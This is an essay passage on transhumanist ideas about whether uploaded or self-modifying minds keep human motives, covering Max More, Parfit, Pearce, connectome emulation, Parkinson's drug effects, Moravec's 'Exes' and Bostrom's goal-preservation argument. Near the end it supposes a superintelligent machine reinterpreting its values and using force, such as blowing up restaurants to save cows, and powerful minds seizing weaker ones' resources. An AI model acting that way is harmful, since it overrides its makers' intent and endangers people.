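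Between 1992 and 1998 the ideal grew from a stronger and cleverer person to one who also has different feelings. In 1993 More had written about the subject at greater length in "Technological Self-Transformation", an essay in the magazine Extropy. His later essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by Humanity+, traces the term "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter oneself as one chooses, to his work of that year. There he also expected posthumans to have more joy and less anger, or whatever changes each of them preferred, so a posthuman could choose to have more anger instead.

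After hearing More speak in August 1997, Anton Sherwood (1997) wondered on the list, in *self-transformation*, whether he might like something to purge himself of hypocrisy, but then decided it wouldn't sell. He was joking, but a treatment for cruelty might also sell poorly, since the people who most need it may be the least likely to want it.

### A letter of complaint

More's best-known statement of the ideal is *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 1999), a speech in the form of a letter, which he read at the Extropians' fourth conference, in Berkeley in 1999. He thanks nature for reason, curiosity and empathy, but complains that people age and die just as they begin to grow wise, that they have poor impulse control and "tribalistic, xenophobic urges", and that nature forgot to supply an operating manual.

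More therefore announced seven amendments to the human constitution. Most of them concern lifespan, senses, intelligence and the body. The fourth would add a "metabrain", a network of sensors and processors to make people more self-aware and let them adjust their emotions. The sixth deals directly with motives: "We will cautiously yet boldly reshape our motivational patterns and emotional responses". People would do this in ways that they, "as individuals, deem healthy". They would refine their emotions and give up the need for dogmatic certainty that keeps them from correcting themselves.

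Max More let the person making the change decide what counted as healthy, whereas a doctor judges a heart by a standard that does not depend on the patient's preferences. A professional soldier might sincerely consider it healthy to feel less pity. Reducing the need for certainty would also affect every later decision, because someone who has become comfortable with doubt will be readier to question the motives that survived the first round of changes.

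More denied that any of this meant leaving humanity behind. In a post to the list that August, he said he had tried the word "ultrahuman" in place of "posthuman" in his talk. He wanted Extropians to argue that they were refining humanity rather than abolishing it, and that changing nature is central to human nature. Two years earlier, in *Beyond the Machine* (More 1997), he had argued that technology could make people "more human than human", by which he meant less mechanical.

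This uses "human" as a compliment. People get both xenophobia and curiosity from evolution and upbringing, so both are human in that sense, but More would keep only curiosity. If the word covers only our best qualities, people who refine themselves will certainly remain human, but calling them human won't tell their neighbours which motives they will have.

In the version of *A Letter to Mother Nature* posted on his blog, More (2009) changed "ultrahuman" to "transhuman" but left the sixth amendment unchanged. A reader named Max King asked what status ordinary humans would have in a society of people altered to different degrees, a question that none of the seven amendments covers.

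### How a person can change and survive

Anyone who plans to change this much has reason to ask whether they will still be the same person afterwards. More had studied this question in his 1995 doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self* (the self through time). Gregory Sullivan, a member of the list, recommended it to Bostrom in 1997, saying it dealt with a central concern for any being able to transform itself radically. According to the *Abstract* (More, 2014), the dissertation fills out the theory of the British philosopher Derek Parfit but disagrees with some of his conclusions.

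Parfit held that a person's survival consists of psychological links and nothing deeper. *Connectedness* means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's walk, carrying out last week's intention or still having the same desire. *Continuity* means overlapping chains of these links. A woman of 80 may have little in common with the girl she was at eight, but she is the same person because strong links join each day of her life to the next. Parfit counted the links from one day to the next as strong if there were at least half as many as people normally have.

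*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (More, 2014) argues that some of the psychological links that make someone the same person over time matter more than others. If More woke up with all of Winston Churchill's memories but remained timid and uninterested in politics, he would still be himself, with some strange memories. He therefore gives memories and everyday beliefs little weight, dispositions rather more, and values and long-term projects the most.

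To distinguish values from other desires, More adapted a thought experiment from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a pill lets people add, remove, strengthen or weaken desires for things as ends in themselves. They can decide how to use it only by consulting their other desires. A drinker's craving for alcohol may be his strongest desire, but it conflicts with his wishes to stay healthy, keep his job and stay married, so he removes it. A liking for lemon meringue pie would survive, but hardly anything else he wants depends on it. His values are the desires that survive and that many of his other desires support.

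White thought some commitments are unconditional and always win such conflicts. More doubted this. Someone who has resolved never to lie to his friends may later see how much the truth can hurt them, and soften the rule. In More's view, a rational person should be open to revising any commitment.

White used the pill only to define values, but the sixth amendment promises something very like it. More's theory of what a value is can therefore also predict how people would use the technology.

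More then considered whether such people would survive their own improvements. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (More, 2014), discusses an imaginary operation described by the philosopher Raymond Martin. It is painless, cheap and almost instantaneous, and it makes people stronger, cleverer, more patient and more generous, but the more it improves them, the more of their past they forget. Martin believed that most people would accept the operation and would thereby cease to exist, which shows that they want to be fulfilled more than they want to continue existing.

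More agreed that many people would have the operation, but he thought most of them would survive it. He thought memories matter little to whether a person survives. New abilities don't reduce connectedness, because it measures how much of the earlier person remains in the later one, regardless of what has been added. Most importantly, people choose an ideal self by the values they already have, so someone who values honesty would not want to become a liar. More made an exception for people whose values are weak or who dislike most of what they are, because the operation might replace them with somebody else.

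He also thought the speed of change mattered, and that Parfit's threshold of one half per day was arbitrary. Someone who lost 40 per cent of his characteristics every day would pass Parfit's test each evening, yet after four days he would have only about 13 per cent left (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). More doubted that anyone could come through this intact unless he kept his core values. He proposed instead that a person continues as long as he can *assimilate* the changes, that is, fit them in with everything else about him, and that beyond that point the personality breaks up.

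### Jealousy, grief and family

A hypothetical example shows what this theory implies about motives. A doctor called Ruth has the pill and uses it three times. Her whole personality has a weight of 100, of which jealousy accounts for 1, grief for 4 and partiality to her family for 25. These numbers are only illustrative, and More himself warned against pretending to measure such things precisely.

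Ruth first removes her jealousy, which has always spoiled her pleasure in her friends' successes. More held that a trait people dislike is still part of them, so she has lost part of herself, and the total falls to 99. But she had been working against her jealousy for years, so it had little influence on her life, and she has lost nothing she valued. If Tooby and Cosmides were right that jealousy of rivals protects a person's place among her friends, Ruth may be surprised to find that she puts less effort into her friendships.

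Next she removes her grief for her brother, who died a year ago. If she removes only the sleepless nights, she loses very little. But her grief also includes wishing he were alive, visiting his widow and keeping his letters, and if she removes all of that, the total falls to 95. On More's account, this is the first step at which she may have lost something that matters to her. Whether she has depends on how many of the other things she cares about support her grief. She might have wanted somebody to go on missing her brother even if she stopped wanting it herself, and removing that wish does not fulfil it. She will feel no loss afterwards, so her contentment is not evidence that she has lost nothing.

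Finally, Ruth decides that every child matters equally, and removes her preference for her own daughter. Max More listed several signs that a trait is central to someone: many other traits depend on it, it operates in many parts of life, it resists change, it overrides other traits when they conflict, and the person would feel fundamentally changed without it. Ruth's preference for her daughter shows all of these signs. It has affected where she lives, which jobs she takes and what she saves for. The total falls to 70, by far the largest drop.

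Yet on the same account, Ruth survives if she can assimilate the change. If she took the pill one afternoon, she would come home to a child she cared about no more than any other, and to a house and a savings plan she no longer had much reason to keep. That might be too much to absorb. Over ten years, she could rearrange her life and might consider the result an improvement.

Her daughter would probably disagree. More's theory is about whether the person who changes survives, so it covers Ruth's losses but not other people's. How she became impartial also matters to them. Strangers have gained a great deal if she now cares about every child the way she used to care about her daughter, but nobody has gained anything if she now cares about her daughter only the way she used to care about strangers.

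Ruth could also keep changing. If she lost 30 per cent of what remained each decade, less than 3 per cent of the original would be left after a century (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Max More accepted this consequence, writing that he would survive even if connectedness eventually fell to zero, as long as it fell gradually, though he would prefer to keep most of what he was. So a person's survival does not guarantee that her motives survive.

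### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

David Pearce, who later founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wanted a more radical redesign. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he published on the web in 1995, he argued that pain and misery evolved because they helped genes spread, and that people should use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including animals. He wanted people to stay motivated rather than sink into a contented stupor, with differences between degrees of bliss replacing the difference between pleasure and pain.

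If only the differences between feelings guide choices, engineers could raise every feeling by the same amount without changing what a person chooses. Suppose that on a scale where zero is neutral, burning one's hand on a stove feels like −60 and standing in a warm kitchen feels like +10. If engineers could add 100 to every feeling, the burn would feel like +40 and the kitchen like +110. The difference would still be 70, so the person would have as much reason as before to take his hand off the stove. His motives would still be human except in how they feel.

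The arithmetic is less convincing for feelings about other people. A father whose child died would feel somewhat less blissful than usual, and many people would hesitate to call that grief. Sympathy may also depend partly on remembering one's own pain, and Pearce's descendants would have none to remember. Their weaker sympathy might matter a good deal to any unaltered people who still felt pain.

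Max More let each individual choose how to change, while David Pearce chose one direction for everybody. Pearce's posthumans are therefore more predictable, since we know at least that they are supposed to oppose suffering. But a powerful mind that held this aim strictly would have a reason to redesign others, whether or not they had asked.

### The conflict with inherited motives

Reassuring the public that posthumans will keep human motives conflicts with advising posthumans to change those motives. An Extropian who wants to do both has to say which motives will stay and why.

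The ideal also undermines one of the better reasons for trusting early uploads, Hanson's point that their makers would not understand the brain well enough to alter its motives. In his letter, More treats that ignorance as a defect to be fixed, describing it as a missing operating manual.

The best reply comes from More's theory of values. People will use their own higher values to decide how to revise their motives, so they will mostly remove motives that conflict with the rest. A generous woman with a streak of spite, for example, will remove the spite. Her motives will then be closer to what she always wanted them to be, and her neighbours will be better off than if she had kept all the motives she inherited.

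In this theory, a value counts as higher because other desires support it, and those desires need not be kind. The argument is persuasive about a generous woman, but a ruthless businessman who is sometimes troubled by pity would find that it conflicts with nearly everything else he wants, and he would remove it for the same reason that she removed her spite. Max More recognized this, writing that an ideal self need not be a moral ideal, and that while one person may want more empathy, another may dream of becoming "more destructive or intimidating".

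A person's present values also don't always determine the outcome. Suppose that a scientist cares equally about his research and his family, and each constantly interferes with the other. If he first strengthens his love of research, his attachment to his family will look like a distraction, and he may weaken it. If he first strengthens his attachment to his family, he may weaken his ambition instead. The two resulting men would have started with the same values, and each would be coherent and satisfied with his choice, but they might treat other people very differently.

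A deeper difficulty is that the higher values can themselves be revised, so a value that guides one revision may be gone by the next. Max More expected his own values to evolve as he came to understand himself and the world better, and he regarded this as development. He also wrote, "Your 'values' are not your values if you would do away with them." Taken strictly, this means no one can knowingly edit away a value, because anything a person chose to discard was never one of their values. Yudkowsky asked Bostrom whether fundamental values were simply the ones that don't change, and the same question applies here.

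The reply therefore supports only the conclusion that the first round of changes will reflect the values of the human who makes them. That gives some assurance, especially if the changes are slow and other people can object between rounds. It gives much less assurance about the tenth round, when the person choosing the changes has already been shaped by the previous nine.

In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco says that he and More remain dedicated to morphological freedom and the continual improvement of the human condition, though More has become more cautious about how soon the technology will arrive. In the abstract of his 2009 conference paper *Hyperagency and Hope*, More accused many critics of transhumanism of "idolizing" the natural limits of human biology. Some of them no doubt do. But someone who hopes that a much more powerful neighbour will still feel guilty about theft may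 simply want to protect his own property, and need not think that nature did a perfect job.

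## Whether copying a brain would copy its motives

More's theory of self-revision assumes that people start with values they want to keep. An upload would start with the original person's values only if the copying preserved them. Hanson argued that a good enough model of a brain will respond as the brain did, and so will want what the person wanted. But every scan records some features of a brain and leaves out others, and motives may depend on the features it leaves out. Several people who took uploading seriously raised this doubt.

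### Doubts from the 1990s

Hanson worried about copies with faulty hormones, and he expected most early attempts, which he called "proto-uploads", to fail over some such detail. He thought even a good copy would probably go mad or attempt suicide unless someone connected it to the world, though very crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make its life worth living.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) concluded that a human mind in a computer would need at least the illusion of a body. He wrote, without giving a source, that a person floating in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water begins to hallucinate after twelve hours. He compared the mind to a television that is tuned to an empty channel and keeps turning up the amplification. An upload might later replace so much of itself that it could do without a body, but Moravec would no longer call the result human. He put the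 brain at under 10¹⁵ bits, and guessed that a body and its immediate surroundings might need a thousand times more. On those figures, about 99.9 per cent of the data would come from somewhere other than the brain scan. Programmers would have to decide, for instance, how quickly the simulated stomach empties, and so how often the upload wants to eat.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles made a broader objection in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She started from Moravec's robot surgeon and wondered how such an intelligent man could believe that a mind can be separated from its body. She traced the belief to the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers and cyberneticists learned to treat information as a pattern independent of whatever carries it. People later came to think of minds in the same way. Hayles replied that information always needs something physical to carry it, and that human minds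 depend on human bodies. Moravec could accept the first point, since an upload runs on a physical computer. The second is more damaging if true, but no one can learn from the history of an idea which parts of a body a copy could do without.

In a November 1999 post to the Extropians list, the British science fiction writer Charles Stross raised the possibility that microtubules, which form a skeleton inside each neuron, do much of the brain's computing, and that neurons store long-term memories internally. If so, researchers who saw only the signals coming out of the neurons might underestimate the brain's complexity by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. Stross admitted that he was not up to date with neurobiology, but he would not rule this out until somebody knew how the brain encodes long-term memory.

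If computers doubled in power every 18 months, making up for an error of that size would take 50 to 60 years. That delay would not change what uploads want. The more serious problem is that a scan of the connections between neurons would miss anything stored inside the neurons. A man may be loyal to a friend because he remembers what the friend once did for him, and a copy without that memory might treat the friend as a stranger.

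### How chemistry changes a fixed circuit

A *connectome* is a complete map of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system. It shows which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, but not how readily the neurons respond at a given moment. That depends partly on *neuromodulators*, chemicals such as dopamine that make whole groups of neurons more or less responsive, and on hormones, which arrive in the blood.

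A model neuron shows how this can change what an animal wants. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulate a fly with neurons that rest at −52 millivolts and fire above −45. Each active synapse gives the neuron a push of 0.275 millivolts, but the push fades quickly and the neuron leaks, so only about 16 per cent of it appears as a change in voltage. A resting neuron therefore fires only when about 162 synapses act at once (7 ÷ (0.275 × 0.1575) ≈ 162).

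Suppose a fly's sugar-tasting neurons make 140 synapses onto a neuron that starts feeding, but these are too weak to make the fly eat when it tastes sugar. If hunger then releases a hormone that makes each synapse 25 per cent stronger, 130 synapses would be enough, so the fly eats. The connectome is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the fly wanted food.

Real nervous systems contain a great deal of this chemistry. The worm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, but its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on neurons for seconds to hours. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, because neurons also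 communicate outside their synapses.

These problems do not make copying impossible. Hanson's method requires the internal state of every unit as well as its connections, and a scan could in principle measure hormones too. But the copy also needs the mechanisms that raise and lower those hormones. If technicians scanned a woman before breakfast and copied her hunger as a fixed number, the copy would stay hungry however much it ate.

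Present methods are a long way from this. Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, which reveal very little about which chemicals a neuron releases or which receptors its neighbours have. Software has to predict the chemicals from the images, and it makes mistakes. A fly has a neuron called APL that quiets the cells representing odours. In Minnick and colleagues' model it excites those cells instead, because the software predicted the wrong transmitter. The researchers knew about the error and kept it because they wanted to test the connectome as read, but people preparing to upload someone might not know about a similar error.

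### Parkinson's drugs and new appetites

Parkinson's disease gradually deprives the brain of dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, or with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

The largest survey of these impulse control disorders, *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010), covered 3,090 patients. The researchers selected patients at random during scheduled visits to clinics across the United States and Canada and interviewed them about all four behaviours, and a manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. About 14 per cent of the patients had a disorder, and a third of those had more than one kind of symptom,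 according to the German neurologists' guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*.

To learn whether the drugs came before the urges, which a survey taken at one moment cannot show, Jean-Christophe Corvol and his colleagues in France followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for about three years on average. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) gives their results. Of the 306 patients who had no disorder at the start, 94 developed one. The researchers estimated that over five years, 52 per cent of people who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment increased the risk.

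Parkinson's disease alone does not seem to cause impulse control symptoms. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) found them in 18.5 per cent of 168 patients who had not yet started treatment and in 20.3 per cent of 143 healthy people.

These studies were not randomised, and doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are also more prone to the disorders. The drugs' effect may therefore be smaller than the French figures suggest. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) covered 470 patients in Luxembourg and found symptoms in 15.4 per cent of those taking agonists and 6.9 per cent of the rest.

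The effects of changing treatment are harder to explain away. Corvol's group followed 30 patients with impulse control disorders who stopped taking agonists, and after a year half of them no longer had the disorders. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 63-year-old man who developed an urge to smoke while taking the agonist pramipexole. The urge disappeared when he stopped the drug and returned when he switched to another agonist.

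The mechanism is still uncertain. Normally, neurons release a burst of dopamine when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. An agonist may stimulate the receptors so much that the dips no longer register. Patients with these disorders do learn less from bad outcomes, so they may keep gambling after they lose. Pramipexole also binds about 100 times more strongly to one type of dopamine receptor, D3, than to another, D2. An electron microscope barely shows the difference between receptors, so people building an upload might get the balance wrong and turn a careful person into a compulsive gambler.

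Moravec's surgeon relied on the patient to report any difference. That would be a poor check if the procedure had changed what bothers the patient, because he might not complain about the change. Some patients whose behaviour has changed see nothing wrong with it, even when their families are very worried.

These findings do not show that a person's wants depend only on brain chemistry and not on the connections between neurons. Half of the patients who stopped taking agonists still had a disorder a year later, so long treatment may also alter those connections. On the French estimate, nearly half of the people taking agonists would go five years without developing a disorder. Hanson had appealed to the brain's stability against small disturbances, and in those patients the brain seems to have stayed stable under a fairly large one.

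### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them for the same internal reasons. Their example is a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might copy her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. Motives raise the same difficulty, because a program could repeat a kind woman's opinions without containing anything that would make it kind in a situation her diary never mentions.

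According to the report, some people hope emulation will make it easier to align machines with human values, which is similar to the hope of the 1990s. But the report does not address whether an emulation would preserve personality. It rates existing models on ten dimensions, and none scores highly on all of them.

Raw processing power is no longer the main hardware problem, even for the brains of mammals. Researchers have run highly simplified simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but they lack data. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

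Simulations of worms and flies are much more advanced. The most detailed worm model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the animal's 300 neurons and moves its simulated body in a realistic zigzag. Real worms also learn, sleep and lie still after a large meal. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues reported a simulated fly with 172,433 neurons. They took its settings from an earlier model and did not train it. In a simulated body, the fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping the number of connections the same, it reached only 18 per cent of them.

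The brain contributed little to what looks like a copied appetite. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the left and right to work out the turn. The network supplied one number, the *valence*, which determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away from it. Valence is the nearest thing in the model to liking a smell. But when the researchers removed the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours, and fixed the valence at 1.44, the fly again reached every source in the test arena. If a constant can replace the learning centre, the test provides little evidence about whether wiring stores what a particular fly likes. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system a month later and also traced the navigation to the hand-written rule.

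The learning experiments are more informative. The researchers weakened certain synapses whenever an odour coincided with a punishment signal. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of 20 trained flies reached the source. But the signal worked almost as well with no odour present, because about two thirds of the cells that should represent odours were firing anyway. After the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength, only flies that had met the odour and the punishment together avoided the odour. So the wiring supported a learned dislike, but only after a correction that was not in the connectome. The researchers also had to impose the punishment signal from outside, because the fly's dopamine neurons did not generate it.

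A thirsty fly extends its proboscis when it tastes water. Water activates the neuron responsible for this in the earlier model, but never in Minnick's. Neither model represents how thirsty the fly is, so neither can reproduce how a fly responds to water when thirsty and ignores it after drinking.

Muñoz Arias simulated the connectomes of two flies, one female and one male. Both simulations extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted a push on the leg, but neither could walk on six legs or fly stably without an engineered controller. The female network followed a moving pattern only to the right, because much of its left visual system is unlabeled in the data. A difference in behavior between two emulated animals may therefore come from the scan data rather than from the animals.

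A trained controller can hide such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into the controller of a walking body, which is useful for studying movement. But Minnick and colleagues point out that a worm's connectome also made a fly's body walk like a fly when a trained decoder linked the two.

### An experiment on individual animals

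All these tests measure whether a simulated fly behaves like flies in general, but Hanson's argument requires a copy of a particular fly to behave like that individual rather than like another fly.

Young zebrafish would be good subjects for testing whether copying a brain copies its motives. They hunt and dart away from threats, and because they are transparent, researchers can record activity across most of the brain before scanning it. Suppose a laboratory tests many of them over several days and picks six that differ consistently in how easily a shadow frightens them and how long they keep hunting after a meal. With slightly older fish, it could also measure how much each one seeks company. A second team receives the six scans without knowing which fish is which, builds the emulations and runs the same tests on them. Someone who sees only the results then tries to match each emulation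 to its original. Random guessing would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching all six correctly (6! = 720).

Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish work at roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a brain of 100,000 neurons would cost about $10 million, and mapping all six would cost $60 million. That is expensive for a study of timid fish, but preferable to finding out from the first human uploads whether copying a brain copies its motives.

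The second team should build each fish twice, once from the wiring alone and once with added measurements of its receptors, hormones and neuropeptides. If the wiring alone is enough for a match, Hanson's argument becomes much stronger. If only the versions with chemical measurements match, copying can still preserve motives, but today's connectomes don't contain enough information to do it. The team should also feed the emulations and check that they stop hunting, because a permanently hungry copy could be mistaken for a greedy fish. A complete failure would be harder to interpret, because the models might be missing something essential or just be badly made.

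Fish have no moral convictions to copy, but the laboratory could test whether a scan copies learned fears. Before the scans, it could train three of the fish to fear red light and the other three to fear blue. If each emulation avoided the colour its original had learned to fear, the scan would have captured a motive acquired during the animal's life, and Stross's doubt about long-term memory would be much weaker.

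## Whether a mind that grows and edits itself stays human

Even if an emulated fish feared the right colour on its first day, it might have different fears a year later. A fish changes only by learning and ageing, but an uploaded person could also replace parts of her own mind. Moravec thought she would have to do this to earn a living.

### What it costs to stay human

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (*Extropy*, 1993), Moravec imagined a distant future in which intelligent machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Programs live there beside uploaded people in simulated bodies. They all trade their work for memory and computing time, and those who produce too little to get enough of these shrink and disappear, or merge with another venture.

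An upload does badly in this economy. Moravec compared her to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. The native programs exchange data directly, while she has to perceive everything as a familiar object. Another program might appear as an animal, or an accounting entry as a pile of gold. She has to pay for both the simulation that produces these pictures and the parts of her mind that turn them back into abstract ideas.

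She therefore gives up the simulated body, along with the parts of her mind that interpret its senses. Simpler programs replace them, with about the same effect on her consciousness. She still experiences places, colours, smells and faces, but the programs supply only the details she notices. The AIs still have an advantage because they think in ways that suit their work, so she buys programs from them to replace some of her innermost mental processes. She continues until no trace of a body remains in the way she thinks. Moravec called the resulting mind wonderful in its clarity and breadth, but wrote that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

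Moravec guessed that a body and its surroundings need a thousand times as much storage as a mind, which suggests that an upload would save much more by simplifying them than by later replacing her thought processes. If she pays $1,001 a month for storage, $1,000 of it goes on her body and surroundings. If simpler programs can do the same job with 1 per cent of the storage, her bill falls to $11. Replacing her thought processes can then save at most one more dollar, so it is worthwhile only if the new ones work better or faster. An upload whose customers liked her work as it was could keep her original thought processes. Moravec allowed for a few people like this, who would make a living from "human-flavored art".

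Moravec described changes in how an uploaded person thinks, but did not discuss what that person wants. Someone can learn a better method of arithmetic and still love her sister as much as before, but some motives depend on habits of thought. Suppose Nora, an uploaded lawyer, has always hesitated slightly when the other side in a negotiation sounds frightened. This costs her clients money, so she buys a bargaining program that doesn't hesitate. She would still say sincerely that she hates bullying frightened people, but she no longer notices when she does it. She would have refused the program if it had been advertised as reducing her compassion.

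Moravec went further in a passage that Hanson posted to the Extropians list in May 2000, saying he especially liked it. Moravec argued that long-term survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. Short-term demands gradually erode an immortal's heritage until the result could have developed from many different starting points. He concluded that it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry human heritage forward alone or together with uploaded people. If he was right, copying brains can only delay the loss of human motives, though a delay of several centuries would still matter a great deal to anyone alive during that time.

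### Growing and merging

Competition drives the changes in Moravec's account, but Vinge thought that a mind would have to change even in the kindest world he could imagine. He wrote that within a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never increased would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He concluded that an immortal mind must grow, and asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it once was when it had become great enough and looked back.

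Moravec's 10¹⁵ bits can be arranged in 2 to the power 10¹⁵ ways, a number with about 300 trillion digits. A human-sized mind could therefore enter a new state every nanosecond for far longer than the universe has existed without repeating one exactly. Vinge presumably meant a looser kind of repetition. A woman of 5,000 who has forgotten her first 4,000 years might keep telling the same jokes and falling for the same sort of man. Plenty of people live a little like that at 70 and don't want to become something else, so an immortal might reasonably decline to grow.

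Those who did grow would not necessarily lose their old affections. Vinge wrote that the later being would be "everything the original was, but vastly more". Suppose a woman devotes a tenth of her attention to the village where she grew up. If her mind becomes a thousand times larger and her concern for the village stays the same size, the village gets 0.01 per cent of her attention, which is the same amount as before. The villagers may notice no difference, but they will if the village ever gets in the way of something that occupies the other 99.99 per cent.

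Moravec expected the superminds of cyberspace to think of people about as often as people think of bacteria. But he thought they would be so powerful that an infinitesimal part of their effort would replay all of human history many times, in enough detail for the people in it to be alive again. Some replays would be accurate, and the superminds would improve others for artistic effect. A mind that felt much for these people would probably hesitate to make them relive a war for artistic effect.

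Vinge also argued that a strongly superhuman mind might not remain a single, separate self. Such minds would communicate far faster than people can by speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of their egos, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. Many human motives depend on people being separate. For example, two rivals who merge can no longer envy each other, and it is unclear what a debtor still owes after merging with his creditor.

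Vinge therefore thought the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume isolated, unchanging minds joined by slow connections. He suggested, very tentatively, that there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. Minds with fast links might then treat one another with great consideration, but unaltered people, who can only talk and type, would most clearly count as others. Vinge offered the consolation that much of what we value need never be lost, and his examples were knowledge, memory and thought, not affection or conscience.

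### The Exes and their constitutions

Moravec also gave one of the better arguments that some motives would last. His 1994 essay described former humans and orphaned company divisions living in space, which he called *Exes*. They would redesign themselves continually, but a design can keep its form while its material changes. Radio makers kept the same circuit when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and bridge builders kept the arch when they replaced stone with iron. He suggested that an Ex might similarly divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changes often, and a *constitution* of general principles, which it rarely alters and deliberately does not question.

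His reason was that even very intelligent beings cannot foresee the future clearly, especially when it involves minds more complex than their own. Simulations and prototypes reveal only some of the problems. Principles that have worked for a long time may have benefits that nobody can trace, so a cautious mind leaves them alone. This gives a former human a reason to keep her conscience even if she can no longer see its purpose. But the same reason applies to her aggression, which Moravec listed among the traits whose long-term effects are hard to predict.

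He also expected the former companies to keep much of corporate law, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that it would matter less and less to them.

Reputation would also encourage decency, since an Ex could keep records on billions of others, as a credit bureau does, and a cheat's record would last as long as he did. Concern for its reputation gives an Ex a reason to keep its constitution stable, because others would put little trust in a promise from someone whose values may be different next week.

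But a good reputation may not require decency towards those too weak to trade. Suppose an Ex earns 1 unit a year from each of 1,000 partners and could seize a former human's asteroid, worth 50. If a tenth of the partners fear that they will be next and stop dealing with the Ex, it loses 100 in the first year, so it has reason not to seize the asteroid. But if the partners know that it robs only those who have nothing to offer, they have no reason to leave, and it gains 50.

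Moravec's own forecast fits the butcher comparison fairly well. He thought that if an entity failed to keep up, its neighbours would probably eat it and reorganise its matter, energy and useful thoughts to serve their own goals. This might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before converting. A few might escape beyond the solar system. Others might negotiate good terms in advance, like "Faust soliciting bids for his soul". But they could do so only if they had something the bidders wanted.

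The Exes would have one selfish reason to support a rule against eating the weak, since any of them might one day fall behind and need its protection. But the strongest, who would expect to need the rule least, would have to enforce it.

Moravec expected constitutions to evolve, but much more slowly than the rest of the mind. An accident or a long study might alter one slightly, or an Ex might adopt part of another's. More effective versions would spread, and some ineffective ones would die out.

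### Why a rational mind might keep its goals

When Moravec asked why a former human would choose to become a psychopath, he was relying on an argument he did not spell out. Bostrom spelled it out in February and March 1999, during a debate on the Extropians list about a passage in a transhumanist FAQ on giving superintelligent machines an "inviolable moral code". A contributor named Billy Brown objected that this was mind control and would not work for long on minds that could modify themselves. Den Otter wanted people to work on uploading instead of creating such machines. Although the debate was about machines, Bostrom's argument applies to any mind that can edit itself, including an upload.

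Bostrom was willing to let the machine change its fundamental values, because he thought it would not want to. He illustrated fundamental values with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which lives in a small world on a computer screen. RatioBot's fundamental values are in a list that assigns a number to each possible state of this world. It simulates everything it could do over the next ten moves, then does whatever leads to the state with the highest number. A cleverer model also sets itself subgoals, which it can revise whenever it finds a better plan.

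Suppose RatioBot could also edit the list. It values a blue screen at 10 and a red screen at 1, and it considers swapping the two numbers. It predicts that after the swap it would turn the screen red. Its present list rates that outcome 9 points lower than a blue screen, so it leaves the numbers alone. It would have been perfectly satisfied with red after the swap, but it judges the swap by its current values. This is the argument for *goal preservation*. In a line that Brown quoted, Bostrom concluded that a sufficiently rational mind "would not change its basic motivations", though it might rewire particular drives to serve a higher goal.

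The argument applies only to changes whose effects RatioBot can foresee. A robot that looks ten moves ahead will accept an edit that brings a small benefit on the third move and makes the robot prefer red from the eleventh move onwards. Nora made the same mistake when she bought the bargaining program.

### Brown's objections

Brown worried mainly about how a clever mind would interpret its values. He wrote that a machine starting from the principle that harming humans is wrong might extend it to all living things and conclude that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If it also believed in using force to prevent murder, it might blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom replied that the makers could give a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as they had intended. That may work for a designed mind, but nobody designed human motives, so an upload unsure how far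 her sympathy should extend has no designer's intention to follow.

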